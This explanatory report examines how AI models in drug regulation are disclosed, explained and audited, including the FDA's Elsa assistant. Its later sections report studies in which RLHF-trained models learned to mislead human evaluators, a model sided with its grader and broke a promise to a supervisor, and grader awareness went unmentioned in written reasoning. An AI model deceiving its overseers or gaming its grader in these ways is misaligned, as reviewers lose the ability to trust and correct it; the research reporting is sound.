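Mutagenic impurities would suit an experiment on whether disclosure helps reviewers catch errors, because past Ames tests show which predictions are correct. Toxicologists could be split into four groups to judge a model's predictions. One group would see only the verdict, the second would also see a calibrated probability, the third would see the verdict with an explanation, and the fourth would see all three. The researchers would mix mutagens that the model had missed with correct predictions. If reviewers caught 30 per cent of the misses with one kind of disclosure and 45 per cent with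 another, the experiment would need about 160 judgements of missed mutagens in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Twenty toxicologists per group could each judge eight misses. In practice, the experiment would need somewhat more judgements, because those made by the same person tend to be similar.

### Four criteria for judging an explanation

In *Evaluating Explainability*, four FDA scientists (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) propose a way to assess explanations before anyone relies on them. They designed it for AI in medical devices, particularly devices that read images, but hope others will use it more widely. The paper is research, not FDA policy. The scientists count confidence scores as a form of explanation, along with heat maps and similar examples, so a regulator could use their method to ask whether disclosing uncertainty or explaining the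 model improves decisions.

| Criterion | What it measures | How to test it | Possible test for compound X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Rotate an image or add noise, then compare the heat maps | Enter the same molecule in two equivalent notations |
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches what experts consider relevant | Measure how far the highlighted area overlaps the lesion that radiologists marked | Compare the highlighted fragments with those that toxicologists associate with liver injury |
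| Fidelity | Whether the explanation matches what the model used | Scramble the network's weights, or remove the highlighted part of the image | Run the model on molecules without the highlighted fragment |
| Usefulness | Whether people do the task better or faster | Have professionals work with and without the explanation | Count the harmful compounds that toxicologists catch |

The scrambled-weights test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. If a heat map looks the same afterward, it can't be showing what the network learned.

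Lago and colleagues illustrated the criteria with 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them containing a lesion at a known position. They compared two ways of making heat maps. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network and measures the effect, did better on plausibility and fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's general activity. The heat maps also changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the simulated X-ray dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable.

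Researchers can assess consistency, plausibility and fidelity on data they already have, by comparing an explanation with another explanation, an expert's annotation or the model's behaviour. Testing usefulness requires an experiment with people, because it depends on what they do after seeing the explanation. A faithful explanation may still be too long or confusing. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people took 140 per cent more time to process one elaborate type of diagram. When its designers added interactive arrows, people answered 30 per cent faster and were more accurate.

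Testing usefulness requires expensive human studies, so the proposal leaves it until last and lets a regulator reject poor methods earlier. But a regulator who used plausibility as a filter could discard the explanations that reveal a model's shortcuts. Heat maps that highlighted the letter markers on COVID-19 X-rays would score badly on plausibility, because radiologists don't diagnose disease from letters, but the fault was in the model. Lago and colleagues recognise that an explanation can be implausible and still faithful to a flawed model, and want people to assess plausibility and fidelity separately. An explanation with low plausibility and high fidelity should prompt an investigation of the model.

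In their proposal, Lago and colleagues leave the pass marks to each application. For compound X, a regulator might tolerate some inconsistency between explanations if toxicologists demonstrably caught more harmful compounds when they had the explanations.

### When the model knows more than the reviewer

People who use a good model often do worse than the model would alone. Bansal and colleagues list earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, and in all of them the AI would have done better without the people. In one, people's predictions of the risk of low blood oxygen had an AUC of 0.66 without help and 0.78 with an AI's help, while the AI's own predictions had an AUC of 0.81. If a model is much more accurate than its users, an explanation that only persuades them to agree will raise their average accuracy. It will also make them less likely to catch the model's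 errors, especially if its training has made wrong answers persuasive.

In a recent test in theoretical physics, some of the experts' own answers were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write programs, solved 49 of them. The researchers initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they rechecked them with the specialists who had set the problems, they found that Astra was right each time and the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors.

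Stronger models also made mistakes that were harder to see. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and its errors were subtle. In one, it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of those given in the question. Some of the weaker models made mistakes that an expert would spot at once, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. As models improve, reviewers will probably have fewer errors to find, but the remaining ones will be harder to find by reading.

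A disagreement between a reviewer and such a model is still informative. Suppose that the model answers 98 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the reviewer 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 116 times, with the model right in 98 and the reviewer in 18. Always deferring to the model would leave 20 errors and never deferring would leave 100, but correctly settling all 116 disagreements by another method would leave only the two cases in which both were wrong. This works only if reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the model's, a step that also helped the people pricing apartments. If the reviewer and the model tend to get the same cases wrong, more errors will go undetected.

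Because no calculation can settle a disagreement about compound X, as one could for the physicists, the sensible response is to keep the full liver monitoring until there are results from patients.

### The FDA's own AI

Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. The FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for all its staff, in June 2025. Its uses include summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing trial protocols and choosing sites to inspect (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). The agency later replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini.

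In July 2025, within weeks of Elsa's launch, CNN reported the accounts of six current and former FDA employees. Some had found Elsa helpful for meeting notes and summaries, but according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three said that it invented studies. It also gave wrong answers to simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the agency had approved for children. One employee said that anything staff had no time to double-check was unreliable. According to Futurism, another reported losing time because they had to be more vigilant. The FDA replied that CNN had taken its information out of context and relied partly on people who had never used the current version. These accounts concern an early version, and reports from a few anonymous employees aren't enough to establish an error rate for any version.

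Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, has a larger role. It can generate documents, analyse numerical data, draw charts and run custom agents. The FDA has also combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform, HALO, and begun connecting Elsa to it, so that staff no longer have to upload each document. The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output. Its announcement gives no error rates for these tasks, although under its draft guidance the agency would ask a sponsor for performance figures if a similar tool produced evidence about a drug's safety.

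Verification takes staff time, and the FDA is short of staff. Athni notes that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. In November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Athni also worries that reviewers who rely on AI summaries will spend less time with the original evidence and gradually lose the skill to notice errors, which is plausible but so far only a prediction.

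### One AI summarising another's work

Sponsors use language models to write the documents that Elsa may then summarise. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) describes a test by the drug company Takeda and the software firm Weave. Their tool drafted summaries of the laboratory and animal studies for two past applications to begin human trials, one of which contained 61 reports. It produced first drafts much faster than people, but experienced writers still had to bring them up to submission standard.

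Suppose one animal study of compound X found slightly raised liver enzymes in a few rats, and the sponsor's tool leaves this out of its draft. If the sponsor's writers don't notice the omission and a reviewer asks Elsa to summarise the resulting document, even an accurate summary will omit the finding. A confidence score would at best show how well Elsa had summarised the document, and an explanation would point to passages in it. The reviewer would learn about the raised enzymes only from the original study report.

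An agency could get more from its AI by having it compare the sponsor's summary with the original reports and list any differences. *FDARxBench* (2026) tests how well language models answer questions about drug labels. The FDA assessors who helped design it need answers that identify exactly where each fact comes from, and a model that reliably declines to answer when the documents don't contain the information. A reviewer can check a page reference quickly without knowing anything about the model.

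The comparison would also miss some errors. If the sponsor's tool and the agency's tool use the same underlying model, both may treat the rats' enzymes as unimportant. Language models also make mistakes about the rules. In *Sino-US-DrugQA*, four models answered 83 to 86 per cent of questions about American and Chinese drug regulation correctly, and did worse when a question required comparing the two systems. The FDA could measure how well Elsa finds omissions by deleting known findings from old summaries and counting how many Elsa reports as missing.

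## How disclosure rules are gamed, and what limits it

A score like that is most informative to the FDA when nobody has a reason to raise it. Once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to improve the measure without improving what it stood for, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, reviewers might notice that sponsors who write long explanations of their models have usually tested them carefully. If the agency then requires ten pages of explanation, every sponsor will write ten pages, and length will no longer distinguish careful sponsors from careless ones.

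A sponsor can weaken a disclosure rule by choosing which results to file after seeing them. Training a language model to give answers that people approve of can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. The two cases need different remedies because a regulator can order a sponsor to hand over the results it left out, but a model has no file of omitted results.

### Choosing among results

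Suppose a sponsor runs 20 independent analyses of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking favourable by accident. The chance that at least one looks favourable is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 per cent. If the sponsor files only that analysis, every number in the file can be correct, and a reviewer who reruns it will get the same result. It misleads because the reviewer never sees the other 19. Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979, as Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, recounts. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals would contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by accident.

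A sponsor can choose among explanations in a similar way. Several models can be about equally accurate on the same data but rely on different features, so a sponsor who trains many can keep the one with the most convenient explanation. *X Hacking* (2024) names this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only the statistically significant ones.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measured how much room two popular programs leave. Each program automatically trains many models on a table of data and recommends the best. The researchers ran both on 28 datasets, kept the models that scored close to the best one, and calculated

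1 − (share of these models that agree on the most widely shared important feature)

A value of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature was important in only 40 per cent of the models. For AutoGluon, the typical value was close to 0 when the researchers kept only models very near the best. For H2O, the value was clearly higher, although the two programs' best models had almost the same average AUC (0.856 and 0.852). The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers had to limit H2O to 20 models due to memory problems.

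Woźnica and colleagues treat a value of 0 as leaving no room for manipulation, which seems too strong. The liver models might all rank the dose as important but disagree about compound X's ring, which may be what the toxicologist is asking about.

Even with a single fixed model, a company can also choose which explanation to disclose. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision, in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. In their invented example, a lender rejects Alice's application and tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have succeeded if she had identified as male, and the lender withholds that explanation.

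They then simulated an auditor who had the full code and the provider's stated rule for choosing explanations. The provider was secretly avoiding explanations that mentioned sex or marital status. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but after checking 100, found eight that broke the stated rule.

A company could also manipulate the explanations it discloses. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that people can produce fair-looking explanations for models that discriminate, which limits what any post hoc method can guarantee. The review still describes checking explanations as useful. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a scoring method that always rated correct explanations above manipulated ones, but it was tested only on a known form of manipulation.

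Disclosing circuits would also leave room to choose a preferred answer. Of the analyses of GPT-2 small that produced a statement in Mahale's study, 47.9 per cent located the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 43.6 per cent mainly in the late layers. Someone who wanted one of these answers in particular and tried three of those analyses at random would find it at least once more than 80 per cent of the time.

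### Missing trials and leaked tests

Evidence can be selected in the same way, and antidepressants are perhaps the best-documented case. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs with what appeared in journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
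|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94 per cent) seemed positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51 per cent) were positive. Overall, the drugs' effect looked 32 per cent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The researchers could not tell whether companies, journal editors or both were responsible.

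The FDA had the full set because companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to win approval. This is a strong argument for evidence rules that cover everything a sponsor did, not just what it chose to show.

An update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had seven trials of one of them, vilazodone, and journals published the two positive trials but none of the five negative ones. Still, reporting improved overall after new requirements to register trials (2005) and to report their results (under a 2007 American law). The share of negative trials that journals reported in line with the FDA's view rose from 11 per cent for the older drugs to 47 per cent for the newer ones. (The update counts the older trials slightly differently from the original study.) The newer group had only 15 negative trials, and newer trials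 were also much larger, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

AI models have no equivalent of the complete trial record. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks a sponsor to explain why it chose its model, but not to list every model it tried.

Overlap between test and training data, known as leakage, can also inflate a model's score. In the protein-binding benchmark that Graber and colleagues examined, 49 per cent of the test cases had a close match in the training data. To test the effect, they wrote a simple program that finds the five most similar training cases and averages their answers. The program does not model how molecules bind, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, competitive with some published neural networks. When they removed the close matches, the correlation fell to 0.653.

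Most leakage is probably accidental, but a developer whose score benefits from it has little reason to look for it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* calls leakage the most common source of illusory gains when models learn from proteins.

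Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which complex models seemed far better than logistic regression. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. In their 2022 preprint, they point out that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. A general duty to describe the methods would not have been enough. They propose a standard form that makes researchers answer specific questions about leakage.

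### Training a model on people's approval

Developers often improve a language model by collecting people's ratings of its answers, training a second model to imitate the ratings, and rewarding the language model for answers that this second model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

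In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in this kind of work had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, using their own tests if they wished. The researchers, who knew the right answers, compared people's judgements of the models' output before and after training, on 250 questions per task.

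| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: imitated ratings of chatbot answers in general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading: imitated ratings of answers to this kind of question | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

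The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. In the programming task, its programs became harder to read, and even wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

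The researchers tried to detect flawed programs by probing the model's internals. The probe had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. By contrast, models that the researchers rewarded for being correct became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

These figures don't predict how many errors a reviewer would miss today, because the models were small and are now several generations old, and the evaluators had minutes while a drug reviewer has months. But the incentive still exists. Suppose a software firm tunes a drafting tool on past summaries and rewards the ones that passed review without questions. The training would reward summaries that were accurate and complete, but also summaries that left out the finding that would have raised a question.

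### Models that side with their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a related effect in a much more capable model. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. An automated grader scored the model's outputs during the run. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewarded. This is hard to establish because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

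To separate them, the researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leaders or users wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the two copies' behaviour showed whose preference had more influence.

The first experiments used harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

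The researchers then used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87 per cent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

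The 9 per cent is almost as troubling for a reviewer as the 87 per cent, because one who tested only the copy trained on documents favouring honesty would have concluded that the model nearly always keeps its word, and been badly wrong about the other copy.

The experiment used unreleased model versions from one company's training run, and the researchers deliberately gave them false information. The trend was weaker on some of the coding tasks. The results don't show that a released model would falsify a study summary, but they are a reason to test a model under more than one set of apparent incentives.

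Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report describing signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. A monitor of the model's internal signals detected these signs, but the written reasoning never mentioned a grader. Other researchers have found that penalising a model for visible bad reasoning can hide the reasoning instead of removing it.

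### When a duty to explain improves the reasoning

A sponsor that has to explain its model can respond by understanding the model better or by writing more persuasively. It has more reason to improve its understanding if the reviewer could discover that the explanation is wrong.

Suppose the sponsor says the model cleared compound X because of its ring. The sponsor can say this without testing it. The agency could instead ask for a written rule stating which changes to the ring will raise the predicted risk and which will lower it. The reviewer would then choose ten pairs of molecules that differ mainly in the ring, work out what the rule predicts for each pair, and run the model to check. A rule no better than guessing would get at least nine of the ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. A sponsor that expected this test would probably try its rule on other molecules first, and might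 find that the ring has little effect on the model's predictions.

Committing to a plan before seeing the results has a similar effect. One of Mahale's planned hypotheses was that circuits would be no more or less stable than random sets of connections. The hypothesis failed, and because the plan was already fixed, Mahale had to report that.

The same study also shows that a planned analysis can mislead. The planned comparison made the circuits look less stable than random sets, and this result reversed only in a further comparison that used equal sizes. A regulator should therefore accept useful analyses that were not in the plan, as long as the sponsor clearly labels them as unplanned.

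The antidepressant record suggests that binding duties can change what people report, but it doesn't show that researchers designed better trials or thought more carefully about the results. Neither example is direct evidence that a duty to explain makes sponsors reason better.

### What the remedies cost

Hinns and colleagues would rather restrict how companies produce explanations than try to detect manipulation afterwards. They recommend standard methods and reproducible procedures. Drug regulators already do something similar for trials through pre-specification, where the model, data handling and analysis are fixed in writing before anyone sees the data that will decide the result.

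The EMA requires frozen models in late-stage trials. If a sponsor makes an unplanned change to the model or the data processing after opening the dataset, the EMA treats the results as exploratory, and the sponsor can't use them as confirmatory evidence. A sponsor can still try 20 analyses on old data and choose the luckiest, but that analysis then has to succeed on new data, where it again has only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck. This reduces the overall chance of a false success from 64 per cent to about 3 per cent.

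Pre-specification makes it harder to correct mistakes. If the sponsor finds a fault in its model halfway through a trial, it must either agree an amendment with the agency or analyse the trial with a model it knows to be faulty. Pre-specification is also a weaker safeguard for predictions like the one about compound X, because they rest on existing data that the sponsor may have seen before writing the plan.

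The regulator could solve that problem by holding test data the sponsor has never seen, as Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences did when it withheld the Ames results. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops the more general idea of audits that use the auditor's prior knowledge.

Withheld data lose their value if sponsors can test models on them repeatedly. Suppose the agency's test contains 100 harmful compounds, and a sponsor submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true detection rate of 80 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87 per cent by chance. The agency would have to limit each sponsor to one or two attempts, or keep finding new compounds.

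New compounds are scarce for liver injury, and developers can't learn from those the agency holds back. Companies may also object to the agency using their confidential results to test a competitor's model. Preventing overlap between training and test data can require giving up much less data. Graber and colleagues had to remove only 4 per cent of the training cases to eliminate the close matches.

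Rerunning an analysis catches calculation errors and undisclosed changes, but if someone runs 20 analyses and reports the one that chance made most favourable, rerunning that one will give the same result. Rerunning can also be difficult. When Graber and colleagues tried to retrain the leading models in their field, they succeeded with two and found it virtually impossible for most, because the code, instructions or data were missing. A regulator has the power to demand these materials, but the sponsor must have kept them or have a contract that requires its supplier to keep them.

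Auditors can look for what a sponsor left out by checking cases at random, provided they are allowed to see development records as well as the final file and they check enough cases. If 8 per cent of a sponsor's explanations break its stated rule, as in the simulated audit, an auditor who checks ten random cases will miss the problem about 43 per cent of the time. An auditor needs to check 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

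An agency can't check every submission this thoroughly, so audits also have to deter concealment. If concealing a bad result is worth €1 million to a sponsor and the agency audits one submission in ten, the penalty has to exceed €10 million. If an audit finds only half of what sponsors conceal, the penalty has to exceed €20 million.

If sponsors are liable, and so must pay for harm their models cause, they have a reason to look for faults that no regulator has thought to ask about. The EMA already holds sponsors responsible for ensuring that all their models, datasets and data processing are fit for purpose. But compensation comes only after someone has been harmed, and a patient with liver injury might struggle to prove that lighter monitoring made it worse. Liability could also discourage a company from running a test because a bad result might later count against it.

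Developers of language models should also keep the text that reviewers inspect out of the training reward. If they do reward an explanation, they should also require an answer that they can independently confirm is correct, as the prover-verifier experiments did for the helpful prover. Wen and colleagues' results support this, since rewarding correctness misled people far less than rewarding approval. However, reasoning that isn't rewarded for clarity may become hard to read.

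The safeguard has to cover selection as well as training. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the most reassuring explanations has also optimised for reassurance. Reviewers can't detect this by reading the explanations, so the sponsor would need the developer to state how it trained and chose the model, and an auditor would need the training records to check that statement.
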